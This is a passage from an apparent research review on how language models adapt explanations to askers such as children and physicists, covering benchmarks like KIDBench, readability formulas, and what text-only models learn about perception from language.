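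Assistants also change the register of text that people have already written. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models asked for minimal edits to essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. When people revised essays, they typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The paper concludes that models cannot infer and preserve users' preferences. The results are better evidence that models fail to preserve preferences than that they fail to infer them, because an editor who knew how the writer wanted to sound could still make the same changes to fit a strong house style.

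### Whose writing assistants resemble

In *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony*, Alvero, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whose writing is closest to a model's. They compared more than 25,000 college admissions essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with those of about 46,000 applicants. About 36,000 of the applicants were Latino Californians applying to the University of California, and the rest were applying to an engineering school at a private university. The researchers used a program called LIWC to count 76 kinds of words and punctuation in each essay.

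Alvero and colleagues first identified the features that different groups of applicants used differently. The models were closer to applicants with a college-educated parent than to first-generation students on 76% to 81% of the features that differed between those two groups, depending on the model and the university. In the same kind of comparison, they were closer to applicants from areas with more friendships across class lines, which tend to be better off, on 80% to 92% of features, and closer to men than to women on 66% to 79%.

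The researchers then used all the features together to find the human essay most similar to each model essay. At the private university, first-generation students made up 20% of applicants but wrote only 4% of the essays closest to GPT-3.5's and 7% of those closest to GPT-4's. The difference was small at the public university. The result for gender was inconsistent across the two models. Women made up 62% of applicants to the public university, but wrote 72% of the essays closest to GPT-3.5's and 45% of those closest to GPT-4's.

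The models' essays resemble those of better-off applicants fairly consistently, but their resemblance to men's essays is inconsistent. Even the resemblance to better-off applicants is only relative, because the models' essays differed from those of every group by more than the groups differed from one another. The models' essays also varied less than the applicants' did.

Bell's point that one feature can signal either the speaker or the audience also applies here. Applicants whose parents went to college may know better what admissions officers want to read. The models' writing may resemble theirs because both suit that reader, rather than because the models learned to write as the children of graduates. The prompts also left out the applicant's background, so the study measured the models' default voice, not the range of voices they can produce.

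### Registers in web training data

Base models can learn a register only if the training text contains it. Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Register Always Matters*, used a large English web collection in which an automatic classifier had labeled each document's register. It contains roughly:

| Register | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Wikis and information sites | 695 |
| News and narrative blogs | 545 |
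| Advertising and commercial sites | 421 |
| Opinion | 416 |
| Discussion forums | 314 |
| Machine translation | 306 |
| Recipes and instructions | 100 |
| Interviews and speeches | 32 |
| Songs and poems | 20 |

Web text includes many registers, but it has more than 20 times as much encyclopedic description as speech. Most of the speech is interviews and public speaking, which differ a lot from friends chatting. This may be one reason conversation was the hardest register for the models that Nieth and colleagues tested.

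Myntti and colleagues tested how the mix of registers in training text affects models' reasoning and knowledge. They trained small models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, using a single register for some and a mixture for others. Models trained on instructions did well at physical reasoning but poorly on world knowledge, while those trained on narrative did well on questions about social situations. Models trained on the full collection did better than those trained on any one basic register. The best results came from combining instructions, descriptions and opinion. Adding forum discussions and then speech to that combination made the results noticeably worse.

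These tests didn't measure writing style, so they can't show whether the best-scoring models would write worse dialogue. But a developer who chose training text by these scores would remove much of the text in which people talk directly to each other. Forum threads are among the best places on the web to see a writer adjust to a particular reader, because the reader's words are on the same page. A model trained without much of this text could score better on benchmarks but learn less about audiences.

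### From what a model writes to what it knows

*ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) interprets the differences in style between ChatGPT's texts and people's as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. It found that prompting reduced these differences only marginally. It argues that people adjust how much information they put in a sentence based on what they expect their listener to understand, and that language models cannot judge what a listener will understand because developers generally do not train them across a range of registers.

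The web collection shows that the stated reason is wrong about pretraining. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the style, because a model may be able to represent registers it rarely writes in. There are several reasons to think that assistants do represent such registers.

Base models can write in those registers. An assistant starts out as a base model, but post-training could erase the ability. The base model could also be copying surface patterns without representing the situation.

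Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 either a brief instruction to continue the text or the long set of instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. With ChatGPT's instructions, the model's English moved so far from human style that it resembled GPT-4's output more than GPT-3.5's own output under the brief instruction. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, so it was capable of the more humanlike style throughout. The deletion experiment by Anand and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since removing one direction from a post-trained model's activations cannot give it a new way of writing.

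Assistants also detect differences in style in the text they read, as Desai and colleagues found when paraphrasing made reviewers harder to identify. A model can evidently recognize many people's styles while writing its own replies in only one.

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) could show how much of a model's original range of registers is left. Existing evidence only addresses whether fine-tuning reduces that range. Developers trained Llama 3.3 on more than 10 million instruction examples and Apertus 70B on about 4 million, and Nieth and colleagues found Apertus closer to human text in every register except conversation. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the number of examples matters. A better experiment would fine-tune an assistant on a few hundred real conversations and test it on letters and stories. If those also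 became more humanlike, the training probably brought out an ability the model already had, because a few hundred conversations contain little information about how people write letters.

Surprisal offers a test that doesn't depend on what the assistant prefers to write. A researcher could take a simple answer about the sky that a teacher wrote for a child, and measure its surprisal after the child's question and again after the physics student's:

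difference = surprisal(simple answer | student's question) − surprisal(simple answer | child's question)

An assistant strongly biased toward polished prose might give the simple answer a low probability in both cases, but subtracting the two probabilities would largely cancel that bias. A positive difference would mean that the assistant predicts a simpler answer for the child, even if the answer it writes for the child is full of nominalizations.

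## Whether a child and a physicist get different answers

To explain the sky's color differently to a child and a physicist, an assistant has to work out who is asking and know how to write for that person. If it fails, a single conversation can't show which of the two it got wrong. Researchers can separate them by asking a model the same question under three conditions. With no cue, the model sees only "Why is the sky blue?" With an implicit cue, the wording or context hints at who is asking. With an explicit cue, the prompt says who is asking.

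| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Explicit cue and no cue | Whether the model can write for this asker when it has nothing to infer |
| Implicit cue and no cue | Whether the model picks up who is asking and acts on it |
| Explicit cue and implicit cue | What the answer loses because the model has to infer the asker |

If researchers can score how well the answers suit the asker, the three scores give a useful ratio:

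share = (implicit − none) / (explicit − none)

A share of 1 means hints work as well as a statement, and a share of 0 means they have no effect. The no-cue score is only a baseline, because an answer for adults is a reasonable reply to the bare question. When Cao and Huang had GPT-4o judge an asker's expertise from the question alone, it often answered "Unknown".

### KIDBench

Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, tested all three conditions with questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Their benchmark, KIDBench, has 500 questions in ten equal categories. Nine categories cover subjects that call for some care with children, such as bullying, self-harm and online privacy. The tenth has harmless questions, such as why the sky is blue.

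For the implicit condition, the researchers wrote a second version of each question that made it clear a child was speaking but gave no age. In the version about the sky, the speaker looks up from the back seat on the way to school and then asks the same question. For the explicit condition, they kept the original question and used a system instruction (text that a developer places before the conversation) to tell the assistant that it was responding to a child aged 7 to 11.

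Thirteen models answered every question in each condition. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. (It scored a sixth, cultural alignment, only in separate tests that named a country.) Developmental fit means concrete language that suits the child's age. The averages over the 13 models are:

| Dimension | No cue | Implicit cue | Stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
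| Content safety | 3.89 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Developmental fit | 2.30 | 3.52 | 4.69 |
| Emotional support | 2.82 | 4.03 | 4.76 |
| Moral guidance | 3.11 | 3.90 | 4.58 |
| Boundary-setting | 2.70 | 3.56 | 4.47 |
| All five | 2.96 | 3.85 | 4.63 |

Implicit cues added 0.89 points, 53% of the 1.67 points added by a stated age. On the harmless questions alone, the average was 3.82 at baseline, 4.30 with implicit cues and 4.92 with a stated age, so implicit cues produced 44% of the increase that a stated age did.

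These results suggest that models have learned more about addressing children than they use when they have to infer that the user is a child. Most of the 13 models could write a nearly ideal answer for a child, at least by the judge's standards, but often didn't when the only clue was in the message.

The comparison is imperfect because the stated age was in the system instruction and the implicit cue was in the user's message. Developers train assistants to follow system instructions closely, so "I'm eight" might have had less effect in the user's message. A model might also infer that the asker is probably a child but still pitch its answer between a child's level and an adult's, which would be sensible if it were unsure. Asking the models to guess the speaker's age from the same messages would help show whether they failed to infer it or inferred it but didn't act on it.

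The share varied widely between models. Llama 3.2 3B gained 0.24 points from implicit cues and 1.08 from a stated age, a share of 22%. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gains were 1.12 and 1.56, or 72%. The strongest current models may therefore lose less when they have to infer that the user is a child, but KIDBench's results don't include any of them.

Adapting to a child may also make answers less accurate. The judge found factual errors in 3.4% of answers with no cue and 7.6% with implicit cues. Simplifying an explanation can make it false, and a strict judge might count air "bouncing" light as an error. But the implicit versions also gave the models more chances to make errors. In one, the child has seen a video claiming that a whole cup of cough syrup cures a cold.

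KIDBench is limited as evidence about children. It bases its questions on online posts by parents, teachers and childcare workers, so the "child" is again an adult's version of one. KIDBench chose its judge after comparing seven models on 100 answers. The judge's scores correlated with those of the other six at 0.66 to 0.72, but nobody calibrated them against human scores. The rubric is mostly about safety. Its closest dimension to the question of how to explain the sky is developmental fit, and stating an age improved scores on that dimension more than on any other.

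The most serious limit of KIDBench is that it has no adult askers, so a model loses no points if it would answer a physicist as it answers a child. Arif and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers that had received full marks from the judge. The resulting model, KIDLlama, scored 4.92 with no cue, 5.00 with implicit cues and 4.95 with a stated age. It apparently earns these nearly perfect scores by writing for a child whoever is asking.

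The effect of stating the audience can also fade during a conversation. When Arif and colleagues simulated five-turn chats, stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow their decline. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) describes a related problem in models told to tutor Spanish at one of three levels. The models' replies differed in difficulty as intended, but the differences shrank as the chats went on.

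### Answers for a stated audience

Earlier studies of explicit cues were much less favorable to the models. Rooein, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Know Your Audience*, put 100 science questions to four models, including ChatGPT and GPT-3. Their prompts specified the reader, for example "Answer this question for an 11-year-old". They scored the answers with a standard formula, Flesch Reading Ease, which gives higher scores to easier text:

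score = 206.835 − 1.015 · (words / sentences) − 84.6 · (syllables / words)

On the study's chart, text for an 11-year-old should score between 90 and 100, and text for a college graduate between 0 and 30. Only about 15% of answers fell within the range for the requested reader. ChatGPT's answers averaged 17.3 for 11-year-olds and 17.5 for people aged 22 or 23. GPT-3's answers differed in the right direction, averaging 41.9 for the younger readers and 32.8 for the older ones, but 41.9 is college-level text on that chart.

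Rooein and colleagues then trained a classifier to tell the models' answers for "kids" from their answers for adults. It reached an F1 score of 0.95, even though ChatGPT's average reading ease was the same for both groups. It could not tell apart answers for finer age groups or education levels. These models apparently had something like two ways of writing, one for children and one for adults, and the reading-ease formula did not capture much of the difference.

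In *ELI-WHY*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Three human raters then guessed the intended level of each explanation. The majority guess matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Raters placed most of the explanations at the high school level.

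For 40 questions, Joshi and colleagues also searched the web themselves for suitable explanations, looking in research papers for graduate ones and on the Explain Like I'm Five forum for elementary ones. Raters matched 79% of these to the right level. This comparison somewhat favors the human texts, because the researchers could choose texts that already suited the level, while GPT-4 had to write a new one for each reader.

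Raters judged some of GPT-4's explanations for high school or graduate readers to be elementary. The questions that prompted these explanations resembled those on the Explain Like I'm Five forum more than other questions did. Joshi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 overgeneralizes from such questions and gives simple answers to them. If so, a model learns from web text which audience usually goes with a question, and this association can override the audience stated in the prompt. But the evidence is only a correlation, and some questions may have simple answers.

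In a second study, people judged whether explanations were informative to them. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something the reader already knew. Joshi and colleagues included only those GPT-4 explanations that the first group of raters had placed at the intended level. Even so, people with graduate degrees in physics found an explanation both informative and at their level for only 19% of questions. Across all groups, the web texts were about 20% more informative than GPT-4's explanations.

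This is unusually direct evidence about the physicist in the opening example, but the test is hard to pass because a physicist who already knows why the sky is blue won't learn a new concept from even an excellent explanation. The test also provides little evidence about the child, because everyone in the elementary school group was an adult whose education had ended there. The version of GPT-4 tested dates from 2023, so newer models may do considerably better.

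*EduAdapt* (2025) found that leading models still struggled to adjust their answers consistently across school grades. *Children's Expectations, Engagement, and Evaluation of an LLM-enabled Spherical Visualization Platform* (2026) describes a classroom in which pupils asked a model their own questions. Several answers were too hard for them to understand, for instance because they gave distances in light-years or named chemical elements.

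### What readability formulas miss

The formula that Rooein and colleagues used counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it can be badly wrong about what a reader will understand. Take two invented sentences:

| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The phase of the wave lags the drive." | 8 | 8 | 114 |
| "Butterflies and caterpillars are animals." | 5 | 12 | −1 |

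The first is a statement about driven oscillation that few adults could explain, yet it scores as easier than text for an 11-year-old. The second scores as harder than text for a college graduate, but most six-year-olds would follow it.

Science questions make the problem worse because the subject often requires certain long words. A good explanation of photosynthesis for a child will probably use the word "photosynthesis" several times. The formula penalizes the explanation each time, even if the writer has explained the word.

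The formula is more useful for comparing answers to the same question. In Joshi and colleagues' work, GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary readers, 46 for high school readers and 35 for graduates. These scores are in the right order, and they correlated with people's judgments of the explanations. But a score of 54 corresponds to grades 10 to 12, so even the explanations for elementary readers scored at a high school level.

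GPT-4 did adapt by other measures. The share of words outside the 2,000 most common in English rose from 43% in the elementary explanations to 55% in the graduate ones, and the average number of sentences rose from 4.6 to 8.5. The graduate explanations also more often described how something happens rather than what purpose it serves.

According to *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026), simple readability formulas still dominate applied research despite their documented limits. Because of these limits, the finding that only 15% of answers were in range is weak evidence that models fail to adapt. A good readability score is also weak evidence that a child would understand the answer.

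### Answers fitted to expertise

Assistants often seem to pitch their answers above the user's level of expertise. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They used GPT-4 Turbo to rate the expertise shown by the user and by Copilot. It rated 64% of users as novices, but rated Copilot as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. It also estimated, from Copilot's replies alone, how much expertise they assumed the user had. In 57% of conversations this estimate was higher than the rating based on the user's messages, and in 4% it was lower.

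Palta and colleagues found that estimated satisfaction was highest when Copilot replied with a high level of expertise, whatever the user's own level, so an expert-level reply to a novice isn't necessarily a bad one. But the satisfaction scores also came from a model, and the result is a correlation. Conversations with expert replies might have gone well because those replies were more accurate or complete.

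An experiment by Park and colleagues provides better evidence that tailoring answers to the asker helps. Students rated two answers to each of their questions, one from a prompt that included their self-rated expertise and one from a prompt with no information about it. Average satisfaction was 4.36 out of 5 when the prompt included their expertise and 3.71 when it didn't.

In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated new answers to 522 of their questions. This time there was a third kind of answer, for which a model had inferred the student's expertise:

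| Student's own rating | Questions | No information | Stated expertise | Inferred expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |
| All five levels | 522 | 3.59 | 4.01 | 3.98 |

Both novices and experts preferred the fitted answers, as one would expect if the usual answer suits neither group especially well. The share was 92%, compared with KIDBench's 53%.

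However, the two experiments differ in an important way. Park and colleagues used a separate step to infer the student's expertise, then wrote the result into the prompt with guidance on how to answer, so the model that wrote the answer didn't have to infer the expertise itself. The separate step also used the student's typing patterns and rated examples, which an ordinary assistant lacks.

The comparison suggests a simple way to narrow the gap in KIDBench. A developer could have the model first write down who is probably asking, then answer with that description in the prompt. If this brought the scores close to those for a stated age, that would mean the models could already tell that a child was asking but didn't use this when answering. If it made little difference, the models were more likely failing to recognize the child.

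People also reveal what they know by saying they don't understand. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) compared a model's explanations before and after people signaled confusion. A readability formula rated the later explanations 15% simpler on sleep and 14% simpler on black holes, but 38% more complex on the board game Quarto. These averages come from only 14 dialogues, and explaining the rules of a game may require longer sentences.

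### Changing only the asker's voice

The most direct test would be to ask a model the same science question in a child's voice and in a physicist's. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models the same factual questions after different descriptions of the asker, including a young student, a researcher and a senior professor. Claude models used simpler language for askers with a low reading level, though they sometimes answered less accurately, and more complex language for askers with more authority. This is good evidence that models respond to a statement about the asker, but because the wording of the questions never changed, it doesn't show whether they can infer who is asking from the wording alone.

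Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles. One style had more hedges, tag questions, uses of "we" and adjectives like "lovely", which earlier research associates with women. The other was more direct. The four models they tested generally wrote plainer text for requests in the first style, and GPT-4's responses to them were also less formal. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect.

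Mirroring the style of the request may explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of GPT-4's response. Chatty openings may be another explanation. In one of their examples, a request beginning "Let's compose an email together" led the model to open with a friendly offer of help before the draft. Openings like that would make a response more readable on average even if the emails themselves were identical.

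*Lost in Translation* (2026) found that a prompt's fluency affects the rhetorical and lexical quality of the answer but hardly affects its grammar. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a study of occupational bias, uses the reading level of a model's answers to measure how expert the model assumes the user is. The same measure would also work for testing how the asker's voice affects the answer, though the usual cautions about readability formulas apply.

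A good test would start with questions that real children and physicists have asked about the same things. Having a model write the child's questions would be easier but less reliable. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) found that models' imitations of children's writing had correct spelling and differed from children's own writing in vocabulary, sentence length and meaning.

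The questions must also ask for the same information. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) provides a useful template. Its instructions are to rewrite a bank customer's complaint in the voice of someone of a given age and education while keeping every fact and request. People would still need to check the rewrites, because changing the style can easily change the question. In one example from *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), a question about healthy ways to manage an eating disorder became "How can I control my food intake?" A model should answer those two questions differently no matter who asks.

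For the question about the sky, the test might compare these prompts:

| Prompt | Condition |
|---|---|
| "Why is the sky blue?" | No cue |
| "why is the ski bloo" | Implicit, child |
| "What accounts for the blue color of the daytime sky?" | Implicit, physicist |
| The first prompt, plus "I'm six." | Explicit, child |
| The first prompt, plus "I'm doing a PhD in physics." | Explicit, physicist |

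The physicist's wording is a weak cue, since any educated adult might write it. Several messages from the same physicist would be a fairer test, but they would make the prompt longer. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that adding earlier conversation raised the reading level of prompts by about five school grades, compared with 1.6 for an explicit statement about the user. Researchers would therefore need to match the other prompts for length and complexity, for example by adding neutral messages.

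Children and physicists should then each read two answers, one to a child's wording and one to a physicist's, without knowing which is which. The children would answer questions about what they had read, and the physicists would say whether they had learned anything. If the model adapts well, the children will understand more of the answer to the child's wording, and the physicists will learn more from the answer to the physicist's. With a model like KIDLlama, which seems to write for children whoever is asking, the physicists would not learn more from the answer to the physicist's wording.

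One more prompt would help rule out mirroring. In it, a physicist copies "why is the ski bloo" from an old school notebook, explains where it came from and asks for the full answer. A model that represents the reader would explain Rayleigh scattering, while one that matches simple words with simple words would still write for a child.

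## What text teaches a model about how people see, hear and read

To explain the sky to a child, an assistant needs some idea of what the child sees and which words will slow the child down. A model trained only on text has never seen anything, and it doesn't read the way people do. It can still learn a lot about which colors and sounds people find similar, because people's descriptions reflect those similarities. It learns less about bodily experiences that people rarely put into words. Current models also predict text so much better than people do that their predictions have become a worse guide to what a human reader expects.

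### How descriptions preserve likeness

People describe sunsets as red, orange and pink, and some paints as reddish orange, but they rarely call anything reddish green. A model that learns which words appear in similar contexts will therefore place "red" nearer to "orange" than to "green", without receiving any images.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether a model's arrangement matches people's. Researchers can't compare a person's impression of red with a list of activations directly, so they compare two sets of distances instead. For red, orange and blue, it works like this:

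1. People rate how different the two colors in each pair look, from 0 to 10.
2. The researchers run each color word through the model and record its activations h. They compute a distance for each pair, often d = 1 − h₁·h₂ / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖), which is 0 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction.
3. They rank the pairs from most to least alike, once by people's ratings and once by the model's distances.
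4. They correlate the two rankings.

With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Pair | People's rating | People's rank | Model's distance | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Orange and blue | 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 3 |
| Red and blue | 9 | 3 | 0.35 | 2 |

Red and orange are closest in both rankings, but the other two pairs are in opposite order. Spearman's correlation, which uses the differences between ranks, is 0.5. Kendall's correlation, which compares the distances two at a time, is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33, because two of the three comparisons match and one doesn't. Scores from studies that use different formulas are therefore not directly comparable. A real test also needs far more than three colors, since a random ranking of three distances would match people's perfectly one time in six. Eighteen colors, for example, give 153 distances.

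### Colors, tones and tastes

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied this method to 18 common color words. To represent human perception, they used CIELAB, a color space in which the distance between two colors corresponds to how different they look to people. They placed each word at the average position of the color chips that 51 English speakers had given that name. They also put the words into simple sentences such as "the skirt is red" and recorded the activations of three older language models.

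The match was real but modest. The best layer of one model, BERT, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.24, and shuffling the colors removed the effect. Simpler word vectors, which give each word one fixed position based on the words that appear near it, reached 0.23. Much of the structure therefore seems to come from fairly basic patterns of word use. Warm colors matched better than cool ones, which fits earlier findings that people communicate warm colors more efficiently.

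Later models did much better. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli are, after showing them three real human ratings as examples. These are some of the correlations with people's judgments:

| Quality | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
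| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Color | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

GPT-4's ratings of consonants agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. When the researchers split the human raters into two groups, the groups' ratings of consonants correlated at only 0.46.

The scores for pitch, loudness and color may be less impressive than they look, because all three have numerical descriptions. The models received colors as hex codes, which list the amounts of red, green and blue, so comparing the numbers would already give a rough idea of how different two colors look. There is no such shortcut for an oboe and a cello. (Abdou and colleagues avoided this problem by using color words.)

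Still, the models can't have produced their pitch ratings by subtraction alone, because the ratings jumped at exactly one octave, where one note has twice the frequency of the other. Western listeners also tend to hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. GPT-4 mentioned octaves in its explanations, so it may have relied on what people have written about music theory rather than on subtler traces of how music sounds.

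Marjieh and colleagues also had GPT-4 name 330 colors in English and Russian. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, and GPT-4 used both when the prompt was in Russian. In English it overused "turquoise", which was its main name for 46 of the colors and people's main name for 15. So the model had learned, imperfectly, that speakers of different languages divide colors differently.

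The researchers call such results a lower bound on what language contains. If a model recovers the color wheel from text, the text must contain that information, but a failure could be due to the model or the prompt. GPT-4 gives weaker evidence of what text alone teaches than the older models do, because its training included images, but its color results improved no more than its pitch results.

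### Inside the model

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) looked for this structure in each layer of several open models. They gave the models short prompts, such as "The description of sound of musical tone 261.63 Hz", and compared the activations at the last token with human judgments of color, pitch, emotion and taste. They also turned the distances between activations into maps, as one could map a country from the distances between its cities.

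In the clearest cases, colors formed a wheel, pitches formed an arc, and emotions were arranged by how pleasant and intense they are. The structure was weak in the early layers, became clear in intermediate ones and then faded. It lasted longest for emotion. Taste had the lowest and most erratic RSA scores, perhaps partly because few people write about how quinine compares with monosodium glutamate. Even so, its map at the best layer broadly resembled the human one.

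The fading may not hurt the model, because its last layers have to produce the next word, and a model about to write "dark red" no longer needs to represent the whole color wheel. But Singh and Chopra didn't alter the activations, so they showed that the structure is present, not that the model uses it. They also presented colors as hex codes and tones as frequencies, so the model could have used the arithmetic shortcut there too.

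### Asking a model to see or hear

A prompt can bring out more of what a text-only model has learned about appearances. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, gave Qwen3 models captions of pictures and sounds, sometimes with an instruction to imagine seeing or hearing what the caption described. Each model then wrote a continuation, and the researchers averaged its activations over that text. For every caption, they listed the k captions with the most similar averages, and did the same for the pictures themselves using a vision model that had trained only on images:

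alignment = average over captions of (neighbors on both lists) / k

If three of a caption's ten nearest neighbors are also the nearest neighbors of its picture, that caption scores 0.3.

Telling the largest model to see raised its alignment with the vision model and lowered its alignment with an audio model. Telling it to hear did the reverse. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the model without an instruction wrote about where the dish comes from, and the caption's neighbors included a species of lizard and a cultural center in South Korea. When told to see it, the model described fried rice, an omelette and toppings such as shrimp, and the neighbors were other foods.

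The effect depended on the generated text. When the researchers took activations from the prompt and caption alone, the sensory instructions lowered alignment. Rewriting the continuations without sensory words also lowered it. Adding random visual words to the captions lowered it too, so the details had to suit the scene.

This result arises partly because descriptions of food resemble one another. But the model added the omelette and the shrimp from a three-word caption, so it had learned what people would see. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model is uncertain what kind of evidence a text is based on, and that the instruction reduces this uncertainty. On that account, the model infers something about the writer's situation and continues as a person looking at the dish would. The practical benefit was small. The instruction raised the overall score from 64.8 to 67.1 on yes-or-no questions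 about pictures that were described to a model only by captions.

### Senses and movements

Models do worse when asked how strongly people experience something through each sense or part of the body. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. Typical questions are how arousing "flower" is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and how much they experience it through actions of the torso.

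For each feature, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well people agreed with one another. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model did worse than another person would.

| Kind of feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor (7 features) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Sensory (6 features) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
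| Motor (5 features) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results on movement may be poor because people write about it less, or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. They also found that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that people associate with vision. They suggest that training on images helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models on judgments of which everyday objects are most alike, and found that training on images made little difference. Training to follow instructions was among the factors that mattered most.

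A model's ratings may also understate what it has learned. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. Its representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlation with people on an English test set rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised the English score to 0.58 and improved the model's ratings of movement, even though the Dutch data covered only the senses. This suggests that the model already had much of the relevant information and that fine-tuning taught it to turn that information into ratings. But training on the same kind of knowledge in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the improvement was fairly specific to the task.

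Newer models rate words well but seem to use this knowledge less when nobody asks for it. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models rated how strongly they relate nouns to color, emotion and 12 other dimensions, and the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, against an estimated ceiling of 0.89. In a separate experiment, the models listed whatever properties came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. No model's results correlated with people's above 0.37, though the ceiling was about 0.97. The models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Larger models gave better ratings but not more humanlike lists.

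This resembles the gap between guessing a writer's age when asked and using it unasked. Post-training could also explain the missing feelings, because an assistant trained to write like a reference work may list properties the way one does. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help separate the two explanations.

### What people born blind know about color

People born blind, like text-only models, have to learn about color without seeing it, but they also have their other senses and live among sighted people. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals by shape, skin texture and color. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for color.

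Yet color was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known color best. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. A person who knows that a crow is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, but not that it is black.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, proposed that blind people could also learn from patterns in how words occur together, which is closer to how a language model learns. This may work for associations between colors and adjectives. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, reported that many people born blind share these associations with sighted people, and that word statistics contain them.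 But Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colors of animals. Sighted people have little reason to mention that a crow is black. A language model learns from far more text than a person does, and even rarely stated facts will appear in it many times.

*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them.

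In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked blind people, sighted people and what they describe as a text-only version of GPT-4 to guess how many colors various objects have. Blind people's guesses correlated with sighted people's at 0.59, and GPT-4's with each group's at about 0.5. All three guessed more colors for objects that benefit from being colorful, such as a fairy tale book, than for similar objects that don't, such as an instruction manual.

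Blind and sighted people explained their answers differently, though. Blind people reasoned that bright colors catch a child's attention, while sighted people often mentioned books they owned. GPT-4 justified its answer about manuals with "Most I've seen usually have a base color". A text-only model has seen no manuals, but sighted people wrote most of its training text, and it explained its answer the way they talk.

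Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can't show whether a model experiences anything, because it compares only the relations between things. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue, so agreement about those relations doesn't require having seen the colors. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares words to entries in a shared codebook. Text contains the entries and how they relate, but what an entry stands for comes from the reader's senses. The relations may be nearly all a model needs to predict what people write about the sky.

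### Surprisal and reading times

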